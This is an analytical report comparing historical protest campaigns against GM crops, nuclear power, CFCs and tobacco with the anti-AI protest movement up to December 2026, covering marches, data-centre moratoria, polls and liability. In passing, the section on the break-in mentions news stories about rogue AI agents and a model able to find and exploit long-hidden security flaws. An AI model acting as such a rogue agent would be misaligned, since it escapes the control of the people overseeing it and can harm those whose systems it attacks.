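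Harrison attributes the success to the trigger events, to allies in government, such as the Green parties in the French and German coalitions, and to the power of national governments to act alone. The approval procedure also helped. Because a new crop needed official approval before anyone could sell it, opponents could win by preventing a decision and didn't need to assemble a majority for a ban.

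### How much of this the protesters caused

Harrison estimates the protests' influence on the moratorium at 30 to 50 percentage points. Historians and social scientists broadly agree that opposition was decisive. Devos and colleagues say that European law would have developed differently without it, and Stephan calls public opinion and political mobilisation the indispensable driver of reform. Murphy and Levidow's *Introduction* gives the same order of events as Harrison: protests led retailers to drop GM ingredients, and politicians then imposed the moratorium to regain control.

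But some shoppers would surely have refused GM food even without the protests. *Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?* (Bonny, 2003) describes how scandals over HIV-contaminated blood, asbestos and mad cow disease had already convinced many French people that firms and officials would hide health risks to protect economic interests. Bonny also shows how hard the campaigners worked to spread their warnings, and how much of the media took up their arguments. The protests probably turned a general suspicion into a demand that governments could not ignore.

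Stephan finds little evidence for the rival explanation that Europe was protecting its own farmers and chemical companies from American competition. European biotech firms such as Syngenta and Bayer lost out when their home market collapsed, and mainstream farmers mostly turned against GM crops only after consumers had. The American experience is a better reason for caution about Harrison's range of 30 to 50 points. Campaigners made a concerted effort in the United States too, but concern there faded soon after peaking in 2001 and 2002, and the rules barely changed. Protest seems to have needed a receptive public and a political system with several places to block a decision. Harrison's range is plausible where both are present.

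The moratorium restrained GM crops in Europe but not worldwide. Field trials in the EU fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001, and Devos and colleagues report that companies moved many research departments elsewhere. According to Stephan, farmers in 29 countries were growing GM crops on 148 million hectares by 2010, while Europe grew them on about 0.1% of its farmland. Weber, Rao and Thomas found in *From Streets to Suites* (2009) that the German campaign against genetic engineering also weakened the technology's supporters inside drug companies, some of which then invested less in biotechnology at home.

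Europe's restraint on GM crops has lasted. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted to treat some gene-edited plants like conventional ones, as The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the GM rules, however, and the new law will not apply for another two years. The case also shows that protesters can win even when they are wrong about the danger. The Pew Charitable Trusts note that Europe stopped approving GM foods despite a general scientific consensus that they were safe.

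### Harrison's other estimates

The table sorts Harrison's cases by the kind of AI restraint that each most resembles.

| Kind of restraint | Case | Estimated influence of protests, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| National restraint | Tighter British climate targets, 2019 | 40 to 70 |
| | European moratorium on GM crops | 30 to 50 |
| | Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10 to 30 |
| | First national bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5 to 25 |
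| | Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons | 1 to 15 |
| International agreement | Nuclear arms treaties that followed the 1980s protests | 5 to 15 |
| | Kazakhstan's surrender of its Soviet nuclear weapons | 5 to 15 |
| | Tighter international rules on CFCs, 1990 | 1 to 10 |
| Cancelled research | SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight | 30 to 60 |
| | SPICE, a British experiment on the same idea | 10 to 30 |
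| Liability | None | None |

These are one author's judgements. Harrison spent only two to four hours on most of the cases, warns of possible misreadings, and discloses having taken part in AI protests. The ranges express Harrison's uncertainty and don't come from a statistical model.

Even so, the difference between national and international restraint makes sense. To bring about a treaty, protesters have to change one government's policy, and that government then has to reach agreement with others. Harrison thinks the American protests of the 1980s raised the chance that President Reagan would move towards arms control by 20 to 40 percentage points. If the increase was 30 points, and Reagan's change of mind raised the chance of a treaty by 33 points, the protests raised the chance of a treaty by only about 10 points. Their effect shrinks with each additional government that has to agree,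 unless the protesters are active in that country too.

The cancelled experiments suggest that research is easiest to stop when it is small and run by a university. Harvard postponed its test in northern Sweden within weeks of a letter from several environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people. The role of protest in the British case is less clear, because some of the project's engineers had applied for a related patent, and the lead scientist cited that conflict of interest when he cancelled the experiment.

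### Germany and nuclear power

Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. Harrison's range of 10 to 30 points for this depends on which protests one assumes never happened. Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered Germany's oldest reactors to shut down four days after the Fukushima accident in Japan began on 11 March 2011. The order came less than two weeks before an important state election. It also came before the largest demonstrations and most of that month's protests, so the protests that month can't explain much of it.

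The movement as a whole probably explains much more. In 1975 local people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, which was never built. Stephen Milder's *Greening Democracy* (2017) traces the founding of the Green party in 1980 back to that occupation, and Dolores Augustine's *Taking on Technocracy* (2018) credits the movement with producing experts who could challenge the industry's. The Greens entered the national government in 1998 and helped to pass a phase-out law in 2002. Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed itself after Fukushima, partly because it feared losing votes to the Greens. Without the protests since 1975, there might have been no strong Green party to fear, so even 30 points looks low for the longer campaign.

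The success of Germany's anti-nuclear campaign is impressive because a lot of money was at stake. Harrison reports that the 2010 extension of reactor lifetimes was worth about €73 billion in extra profits to the energy companies, and that one of them, Vattenfall, later sought €4.7 billion in compensation. Germany also went through with the last closures during an energy crisis, after Russia had invaded Ukraine. But the campaign took almost half a century.

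French protesters opposed much the same nuclear technology as West German protesters, but failed. Herbert Kitschelt compared the two countries with Sweden and the United States in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986). He argued that a movement's success depends on how open a country's politics are to outsiders and how well the state can carry out its plans against resistance. The French state was relatively closed and strong, while West German opponents could cause delays through the courts, state governments and eventually parliament.

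### CFCs and the ozone layer

Companies used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Environmental groups publicised the danger, many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s. Harrison gives the campaigners 5 to 25 points for the early bans. That may be a little low, since they made an obscure chemistry finding famous. However, the ban was also easy to accept, because manufacturers could switch to other propellants or pumps that were often cheaper.

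Protest did less to bring about the international rules. Countries agreed to cut CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and tightened the rules in 1990. Edward Parson's history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives most of the credit to scientific assessments that both governments and companies trusted, and to how quickly industry found alternatives. A Friends of the Earth boycott in Britain helped persuade the aerosol industry to support regulation, but DuPont, the largest CFC producer, also stood to profit from selling substitutes. Harrison's estimate of 1 to 10 points for the 1990 rules fits Parson's account.

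The United States also had an unusually strong reason to act whatever other countries did. Harrison cites an estimate that if it had applied the protocol on its own, it would have gained about $3.5 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. A country that gains that much from acting alone has much less reason to worry about others cheating.

### The nuclear treaties

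The Nuclear Freeze campaign wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. It collected millions of signatures, won referendums in nine American states and got a resolution through the House of Representatives in 1983, though the Senate rejected it. President Ronald Reagan first suggested that the Soviets had manipulated the protesters, but later told the protesters he was on their side. In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing their land-based medium-range missiles, and a 1991 treaty cut long-range weapons.

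Historians disagree about why Reagan changed. Lawrence Wittner, in *Confronting the Bomb* (2009), gives much of the credit to the peace movement. Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) puts more weight on a series of frightening events in the autumn of 1983, including a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for an attack. Harrison cites Reagan's remark to his secretary of state that year that he might propose abolishing nuclear weapons if arms control remained a heated issue. The remark is good evidence that Reagan was thinking about public pressure, but it doesn't show that he would have done nothing without it.

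The protests in Europe are even harder to score. Hundreds of thousands of West Germans marched in October 1983 against new American missiles, which still arrived the next month. Four years later the treaty removed them. Supporters of the deployment argue that the missiles gave the Soviet Union a reason to bargain. If so, the protesters would have delayed the treaty by stopping the deployment. Gorbachev's choices also mattered a great deal, and American protesters had little influence over who led the Soviet Union. A range of 5 to 15 points seems fair for the treaties.

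The freeze that the campaign demanded never happened. Instead, the governments negotiated reductions in particular weapons. Both sides could verify these reductions, and neither thought they would leave it defenceless.

### Tobacco, asbestos and liability

None of Harrison's cases involves making companies pay for harm, but cigarettes are a good test of that approach. American smokers began suing tobacco companies in the 1950s, and for about four decades the companies paid no damages. They argued that smokers had known the risks and chosen to smoke, and they outspent everyone who sued.

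In 1994, leaked internal documents showed that one company had long known that nicotine was addictive. Later that year, Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers. Because the plaintiff was the state, the companies couldn't argue that it had chosen to smoke. Other states followed, and in 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 of them for about $206 billion over 25 years and accepted limits on advertising. The companies covered much of the cost by raising prices, so the settlement worked rather like a tax on cigarettes.

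Lawyers and state officials led the lawsuits against tobacco companies, but a long campaign helped them. Sarah Milov's *The Cigarette* (2019) describes how non-smokers organised from the 1970s for smoke-free workplaces and public buildings, and won many local rules requiring them. Their campaign made the industry unpopular, which presumably made it easier for elected attorneys general to sue. Activists still deserve more credit for the smoking bans than for the damages. Smoking had also fallen before the 1998 settlement, from about 42% of American adults in 1965 to 24% in 1998.

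Protest had even less to do with the decline of asbestos. Most of the pressure came from lawsuits by sick workers, after a federal appeals court ruled in 1973 that manufacturers were strictly liable for failing to warn them. Johns-Manville, the largest producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and the trust that took over its debts has paid most claimants only a small fraction of what they were owed. American regulators banned most uses in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban two years later. Consumption still fell by more than 95% between 1973 and 2000. Fear of lawsuits probably did more than regulation to end the use of asbestos.

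Both industries had injured enormous numbers of people before liability restrained them, which is a discouraging precedent for risks that would have to be prevented the first time. The more useful lesson is that internal documents helped establish liability after decades of argument had failed to. Protesters may have little influence over a verdict, but they can demand that companies disclose such documents or that the law protect people who leak them.

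### What rain reveals about protest

Historical cases can't separate the effects of protest from those of the discontent that produces it, but researchers sometimes can by using rain. If it rains in some towns and not others on the day of a national protest, the dry towns will have bigger crowds for reasons unrelated to their politics, and researchers can compare what happens afterward in each. They first adjust for how likely rain was in each place, because rainy regions may differ from dry ones in other ways.

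*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used this method to study the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Places with good weather that day had larger rallies, and later had stronger local groups and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections. Their representatives also voted more conservatively in Congress. Each additional protester was associated with roughly 7 to 14 more Republican votes, so the rallies must have influenced many people who did not attend.

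In *Weather to Protest*, Klein Teeselink and Melios applied the same design to the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020. When an extra 1% of a county's population protested, the Democratic share of its vote rose by about 5.6 percentage points. Protests may also have lasting effects. In *Every Day Is Earth Day*, Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) found that places with unusually bad weather on the first Earth Day in 1970 had weaker support for environmental protection 10 to 20 years later, and more carbon monoxide in the air.

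These results are striking, but they may overstate the effect of protest. The method assumes that rain on the day of a protest affects later politics only through the size of the crowd. Jonathan Mellon's review, *Rain, Rain, Go Away* (2024), lists nearly 200 other variables that researchers have linked to the weather, any of which might violate that assumption. A study of one famous movement is also more likely to find a large effect than a study of a typical movement.

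Gethin and Pons (2024) avoided that problem in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* by examining 14 movements from 2017 to 2022, on subjects including guns, immigration and the environment. They compared opinion before and after each movement began, and between places with more and less protest. The protests prompted a lot of online activity but hardly changed political attitudes or votes. The exception was the movement that followed the murder of George Floyd in 2020. The best reading of all this work is that most protests achieve little and a few achieve a great deal, which also fits Harrison's cases.

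None of these studies measures whether protest stopped a technology. A few thousand votes can decide who represents a district, but a change in votes can't be converted into a change in the chance of a moratorium.

### Disruption and violence

Research on tactics mostly finds that violence backfires. In *Agenda Seeding*, Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and found that white voters who lived near non-violent protests became more likely to vote Democratic, while those near violent ones became less likely to. Using rainfall in April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King, Wasow estimated that violent protests shifted white voters towards the Republicans by roughly 2 to 8 percentage points, possibly enough to elect Richard Nixon. But in *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?*, Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019) found that voters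 in Los Angeles became more willing to fund public schools after the 1992 riot.

The evidence on peaceful disruption, such as blocking a road, is more mixed. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports that extreme actions attract attention but reduce support for the group that carries them out. More moderate groups may benefit, though. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) found that support for Friends of the Earth rose by two to three points after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked a London motorway in 2022. *When Are Social Protests Effective?*, a review by Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues (2024), concludes that peaceful protest works best at mobilising sympathisers, while disruption can sometimes persuade opponents to accept a policy change.

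Some campaigners against GM crops destroyed field trials. Devos and colleagues list this among the reasons European research declined, along with legal uncertainty and hostile public opinion, and nobody has separated the effects of the three. Even if sabotage contributed, much of the research moved abroad. The sabotage also took place when the public already disliked GM products. Violence does harm in itself, and a movement that still needs to win people over has more to lose from it.

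### What carries over to AI

AI resembles these technologies in some important ways. A few large companies dominate it, as a few dominated GM seeds and CFCs, so protesters and regulators have identifiable targets. The GM case shows that a campaign can succeed without a disaster. People can also object to a technology on moral grounds as well as for fear of its effects. Stephan notes that many European discussion groups hardly used the word "risk" in discussing GM food, and half of the firm supporters of GM food told Gaskell's interviewers that it threatened the natural order.

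AI differs from most of these cases mainly because of rivalry between states. Europe gave up an industry when it stopped approving GM crops, but it didn't fear that the United States would gain a military advantage from growing them. The nuclear treaties did involve bitter rivals, but protest had a small estimated influence on them, and governments insisted on reciprocity. Mikhail Samin, responding to Harrison, argued that policymakers had never seen any of these technologies as uniquely important to national competitiveness. Harrison correctly replied that some Swedish politicians had seen nuclear weapons that way. But Sweden could give up the bomb without first persuading the Soviet Union to do the same, while many American politicians see AI as a race that the United States can't leave unilaterally.

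AI is also already widely used. Gaskell calls usefulness the "Achilles heel" of the first GM foods, because shoppers saw no benefit in them and lost nothing by refusing them. People who use AI every day would notice if it disappeared. Campaigners therefore have good reason to ask for a pause on new models rather than a ban like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill.

AI companies also have no ready substitute for more capable models. Spray-can makers could switch to other propellants, and Germany could replace nuclear power with coal, gas, wind and solar. An AI company that can't train a larger model can still sell its current one, but it has no other product that would earn what investors expect from the next model. It will therefore resist a pause harder than DuPont resisted the ozone rules. AI companies sell directly to most of their users, so protesters have no equivalent of the supermarkets,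 though large business customers could partly fill that role.

Legal procedure may matter as much as these other factors. European governments could stop GM crops by withholding approval, but American AI companies generally need no approval to train a model. Opponents of AI therefore have to get a new law passed, and in the United States supporters of a technology have many chances to block one. A licensing system would give that advantage to opponents, so protesters might gain more by first winning a licence requirement than by demanding a pause outright.

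The last difference is time. GM campaigners needed about three years after the first trigger event, and had been organising for a decade before it. The German movement needed 48 years, and tobacco litigation more than 40. In nearly all these cases, governments acted after the technology was in use, when they could still reverse course. If forecasts that AI research could be fully automated in 2027 are right, a movement against AI would have to work faster than any of these campaigns did.

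## What AI protests have achieved, instrument by instrument

People have protested against frontier AI since 2023, mostly in very small numbers. By December 2026 they had marched for a pause, a treaty and a halt to new data centres, while families of people harmed by chatbots pursued liability in court. No government has agreed to a pause or a treaty. Residents protesting against data centres near their homes have won the most, and many of them don't particularly want to slow AI down.

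### The groups and their marches

PauseAI, an international group, formed in 2023 to demand a halt to developing new frontier models. Only two people came to its British branch's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office (Foot 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). Two years later there was still no mass movement. Social Change Lab, which studies protest, attributed this to people being more infatuated with AI than afraid of it (*Where is the AI safety movement?*, Waging Nonviolence). It also thought there had not yet been a trigger event for mass protest.

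Three more groups have since become prominent. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside DeepMind in 2025, leads Stop the AI Race. The group's only demand, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), is that the head of every major AI company publicly promise to pause if all the others credibly do the same. Pull the Plug began in Britain at the end of 2025. Its founders, a former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, want legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and unions launched Irreplaceable in August 2026, and it organised the American walkout of 20 October to "Freeze AI".

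| Date | Place | Organiser | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London | PauseAI UK | 2 |
| February 2026 | London | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | About 300 at the peak |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200 |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Between 200 and 400 |
| 20 October 2026 | About 50 American cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | About two dozen outside OpenAI |
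| 14 November 2026 | About 20 cities | Stop the AI Race | 150 in San Francisco, 100 in Paris |
| 21 November 2026 | London | PauseAI UK | Between several hundred and 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | London | Pull the Plug | Hundreds |

Some of these figures are very rough. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* gives about half the Financial Express figure for the same July march. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reported hundreds of protesters on 21 November, while ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues'* (2026) reported roughly 1,000. On either count, the London marches have grown, but those in San Francisco have not.

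Nobody has published a total for the October walkout. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reports two dozen people outside OpenAI, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026) reports dozens at one state college. If all 50 sites averaged 50 people, 2,500 took part. The organisers' page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, cites the 1982 rally against nuclear weapons in Central Park. That rally drew a million people, which would be 400 times as many, but its campaign never won a nuclear freeze.

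Small protests can still work. Harrison found no march of tens of thousands against GM crops in Europe in the late 1990s, yet the campaigners won. But they had supermarkets they could pressure and governments that could refuse approvals, and AI protesters have neither.

### Pressure from inside the companies

AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The letter asked the US government for help with the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said in an interview that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

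This protest was unusual because company leaders joined it. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also offered to contribute to the work, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

An earlier letter, in 2018, put pressure on Google directly. More than 3,000 employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The company could do that alone, whereas the 2026 signatories asked the government to act, which requires nothing of their employers until it does. The 2026 letter is still useful to campaigners, because companies whose leaders signed it will find it awkward to oppose the tools later.

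Individual employees have taken bigger risks. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee who had since resigned from Anthropic, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. The same day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment testing at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK over the next few days. Its director, Joseph Miller, told Foot that Coxon's warning was the moment "the message clicks".

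### Was the Hugging Face break-in a trigger event?

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its own training. The employees' letter came out a week later.

The public was slower to react. On 17 September, eight weeks after the disclosure, about two dozen people came to a rally outside a San Francisco software conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). Far more had marched in the city ten days before the disclosure. PauseAI UK's surge came only in September, after more stories about rogue agents and the warnings from Coxon and others. The break-in seems to have alarmed insiders first, and their alarm then spread to everyone else. By November, marchers in London were calling for an immediate moratorium, and Yeni Şafak links their protest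 to the summer's incidents and the insiders' warnings.

The Sanders-Casar bill, Amodei's call for a slowdown and the change of mood about AI would almost certainly have happened without any marches. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, the largest American march against frontier AI had drawn at most 400 people. Amodei called for a slowdown nine days later, before the October walkout and the November marches. Axios traces the change of mood to the companies' own disclosures, beginning in April, when Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades.

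The marches seem to have influenced the companies and Congress by a few percentage points at most on Harrison's measure. They may have contributed most by keeping an organisation going for three years, so that frightened people had something to join in September. Campaigners against GM crops were similarly already organised when mad cow disease made the news.

### Harrison's forecast, three years on

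In 2023 Harrison thought protests were unlikely to bring about a US pause within five years, mainly because no party in power wanted one. The forecast has been right so far, although protesters now have allies. Besides Sanders and Casar, Senator Chris Murphy has publicly endorsed a warning about the companies' "blind race". In Britain, the prime minister's deputy, Louise Haigh, said in September that the government must "heed the warnings" of the people developing the technology. Those warnings came mostly from company insiders, so this was only an indirect success for the protesters outside Downing Street that day.

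The midterm elections, in which AI was a newly prominent issue, also helped. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly. But AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, which means few members of Congress owe their seats to the issue.

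These allies have much less power than the GM campaigners' allies in European governments had. Sanders and Casar need a new law, and Trump would probably veto it. Unless Trump changes his mind, perhaps because of a worse accident, Harrison's forecast will probably hold until the five years end in 2028.

### What the polls measure

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, think AI is moving too fast, while 8% think it is moving too slowly. This shows politicians the general public mood but not which policies people want, since someone who dislikes the pace of AI may want a pause, better schools policy or just fewer chatbots.

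Polls about a pause are more useful, though their wording affects the results somewhat. In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause in several ways and found 58% to 61% in favour. Jamie Elsey and David Moss of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used a more neutral question in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023) and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Support was up to ten points lower with the more neutral wording, but supporters still outnumbered opponents two to one.

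A ban on superintelligence also polls well if it would end once the technology is proven safe. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban, 64% of Americans said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe or that nobody should ever develop it. The 64% includes both groups, so it doesn't show majority support for the permanent ban in the Sanders-Casar bill.

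Wording matters most in poll questions about China. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked voters to choose between a careful, controlled approach and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach, as TIME reported in *U.S. Voters Value Safe AI Development Over Racing Against China*. But the question described that approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so even a China hawk could choose it. Gallup found in 2025 that about four in five Americans would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, and about as many thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

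Many people evidently want both restraint and a lead, and pollsters didn't ask them to choose. The 2023 pause polls followed an open letter addressed to all AI laboratories, so respondents may have pictured a pause that everyone joined. Pollsters could test this fairly by asking half the sample about a pause that China joins and the other half about one it refuses. Until they do that and get similar answers from both halves, campaigners shouldn't claim that the public supports a unilateral pause.

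### A national pause

A national pause requires either agreement between Congress and the president or a president willing to use existing powers. Protesters can draw attention to the issue and eventually supply votes. So far, the only result they can cite is a bill in committee, which its sponsors might well have written without the protests.

Stop the AI Race has demanded a conditional pause from the AI companies themselves. By July, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had responded directly. The closest to an answer came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said "I think so" when asked in January about a collective pause.

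The companies have offered only voluntary delay, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic credited the protesters for it. The delay also makes the campaigners' job harder, because when people have read that Anthropic is slowing down, the campaigners now have to explain why this isn't the pause they were asking for.

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November showed how little financial pressure protesters can apply. About 30 people gathered outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York, where police arrested several, and about three times as many gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters, according to El Badil's *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026). One protester urged people not to buy the shares, but investors bought about $81 billion of them in the largest listing in history. The listing does give campaigners new options, because a public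 company's shareholders can propose resolutions and sue over misleading statements about risk.

### A treaty

A treaty needs at least the United States and China, and American protesters can put pressure only on their own government. On 14 November, five days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Stop the AI Race held rallies in about 20 cities to demand a treaty banning superintelligence. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* names San Francisco, Washington, Paris, Montreal and Berlin. Joining a similar rally in Beijing would be extremely dangerous. In the United States, a formal treaty also needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate, although presidents can make less formal agreements by themselves.

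The US and China have offered a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Officials were already discussing the channel in September, according to Uno TV's *Manifestantes piden a EE. UU. y China un tratado*, so the November rallies can't have produced it. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" six days after the rallies and one day after meeting Xi, and the meeting is a much more likely explanation.

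A dialogue lets both presidents say they are dealing with the problem without limiting anything. Campaigners could ask for something specific within it, such as a duty to warn the other side of large training runs. They may also have more luck in countries that could help broker an agreement. Both recent London marches ended at Downing Street, and Andy Burnham already wants an international pact on AI. ETV Bharat reports that Burnham called for urgent regulation after an AI-enabled cyberattack on the department that pays British benefits, so here too an incident probably did more than the marches.

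### Data centres as a test of compute limits

Protesters have had far more success against data centres. Residents complain about electricity bills, water and noise, which a town council can often do something about by itself. On 2 November the commissioners of Mooresville, North Carolina, voted unanimously to stop accepting new data centre applications for 12 months. WFAE's *Mooresville approves 12-month moratorium on new data center projects* (2026) reports that 56 other municipalities in the state had adopted moratoria. By August, at least one city or county in most American states had moved to pause construction, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026).

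State governments have been more cautious. *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (Collins, 2026) found in June that bills to restrict data centres were struggling to pass even as local campaigns won. New York then launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, but other governors hesitated to follow.

The November elections may change that. The Insider's *После выборов регулирование дата-центров в США стало политикой штатов* reports that the governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, wants construction to stop until the state has laws to protect residents. In 2023, by contrast, Harrison suggested that companies could escape strict Californian rules by moving to Texas. The change could be important because Texas is among the fastest-growing data-centre markets in the country. Hinojosa still has to take office and deal with the legislature.

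Most of these measures are temporary for legal reasons. A permanent ban on a lawful use of land would almost certainly fail in court, so councils pause applications while they write new rules, as Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) explains. Developers can also challenge a moratorium, for example by arguing that the council had no power to adopt it or skipped a required step. Some moratoria do not yet block any projects. Oregon City, near Portland, adopted a 120-day pause on 4 November, when no developer had applied to build there. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, sees a wider trend of governments acting before developers arrive (*Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026).

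The same group estimated that local opposition blocked about $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. It put the combined figure for the following three months at $98 billion. Delayed projects may still go ahead, though, and blocked ones may be proposed again elsewhere.

Nobody has measured how often that happens. The Insider cites an independent review for the city of Colorado Springs that found almost no national data on what different rules achieve. It also quotes the analyst Neil Osnato, who thinks restrictions may push projects elsewhere without reducing the demand for them. Total AI computing kept growing roughly fivefold a year while the moratoria spread.

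That growth would outweigh the effect of even a very successful campaign. If protests around the world cancelled a fifth of the capacity that companies planned to add in a year, and companies built none of it elsewhere, capacity would grow 4.2-fold instead of fivefold. If fivefold annual growth then resumed, capacity would reach the planned level about 40 days late. If companies built half of the cancelled capacity elsewhere, the delay would be about 19 days.

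Local opposition could matter more if several large states acted together, because developers would run out of sites with enough power. Some would then build abroad, which would make any future American compute limit harder to enforce, since American inspectors can't inspect data centres in other countries. Local opposition is also weak because most of the residents' complaints are about power, water and noise. A company can address those by paying for its own power station, recycling its water and building a quieter cooling system, without limiting what it trains.

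A cap on training is a separate demand that only state or national legislators can grant. They have mostly offered reporting rules like those in California and New York, though California may go further. Marchers have hardly mentioned training caps. The organiser of Denver's October walkout, held outside the state's utilities commission, asked for a statewide moratorium on data centres, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*. A Colorado politician could agree to that moratorium without slowing any training runs.

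### Liability

Judges and legislators decide how liable AI companies are, and none of the main protest groups makes liability its main demand. Families, their lawyers and state attorneys general have done nearly all the work of trying to hold AI companies liable. Their lawsuits are part of the reason chatbot companies introduced age limits and parental controls, and protests had very little to do with it.

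Protests could help by bringing plaintiffs and lawyers together. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke at the February march in London. A student at the October walkout in Florida mentioned the lawsuit over Workday's hiring software, in which job applicants say AI unfairly screened them out. People with a grievance like that may not know they can sue.

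Insiders can help more. Public warnings like Hubinger's make it harder for a company to call a disaster unforeseeable, and employees may know which internal documents a plaintiff should ask for.

A settlement pays the family, usually keeps the terms and the evidence private, and leaves the law unchanged. Bereaved families can't be blamed for accepting one, but campaigners who want to change the law would do better to press Congress for the liability bills it has not passed.

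### The case against the protesters

The movement is small, as its opponents say. Some opponents also call it artificial, as Eastman (2026) does in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*. National organisations did plan the October walkout, with 18 partner groups and a shared slogan, but most national protests work that way, and national planning can't explain unanimous votes in small towns. Foot also mentions sceptics who suspect that the warnings of extinction are marketing by AI companies. That is less plausible because some of the warnings come from people who are no longer trying to sell anything.

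The charge that protesters want different things is more serious. Students in Tallahassee worried about surveillance, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. In Boston, the president of the state teachers' union demanded "schools, not screens", as Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) reports. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists complaints about misinformation, stolen copyright and environmental damage, but doesn't mention extinction, which is almost all that PauseAI's marchers talk about.

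Officials can easily satisfy one part of the coalition and ignore the rest, because a pause on frontier training would do nothing about existing cameras, and keeping AI out of classrooms would not make superintelligence any safer. Harrison doubted in 2023 that people worried about extinction could work with people worried about present harms. The joint London march in February suggested that this was too pessimistic, and the December march had a much broader range of backers than PauseAI could attract alone. News' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists Amnesty International among them. But PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug marched to Downing Street separately that winter, two weeks apart and with different demands. A joint march might have drawn their biggest crowd yet.

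The last objection is that the protesters would damage the American economy and help China. Axios reports that about 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth is in those shares. A sudden pause could wipe out much of people's savings, and voters would notice. The objection applies to Irreplaceable's freeze, which as stated is not conditional on China freezing too. It applies much less to Stop the AI Race, which has always made its demands conditional on other developers stopping too. Even a pause that everyone joined would still hurt share prices, though.

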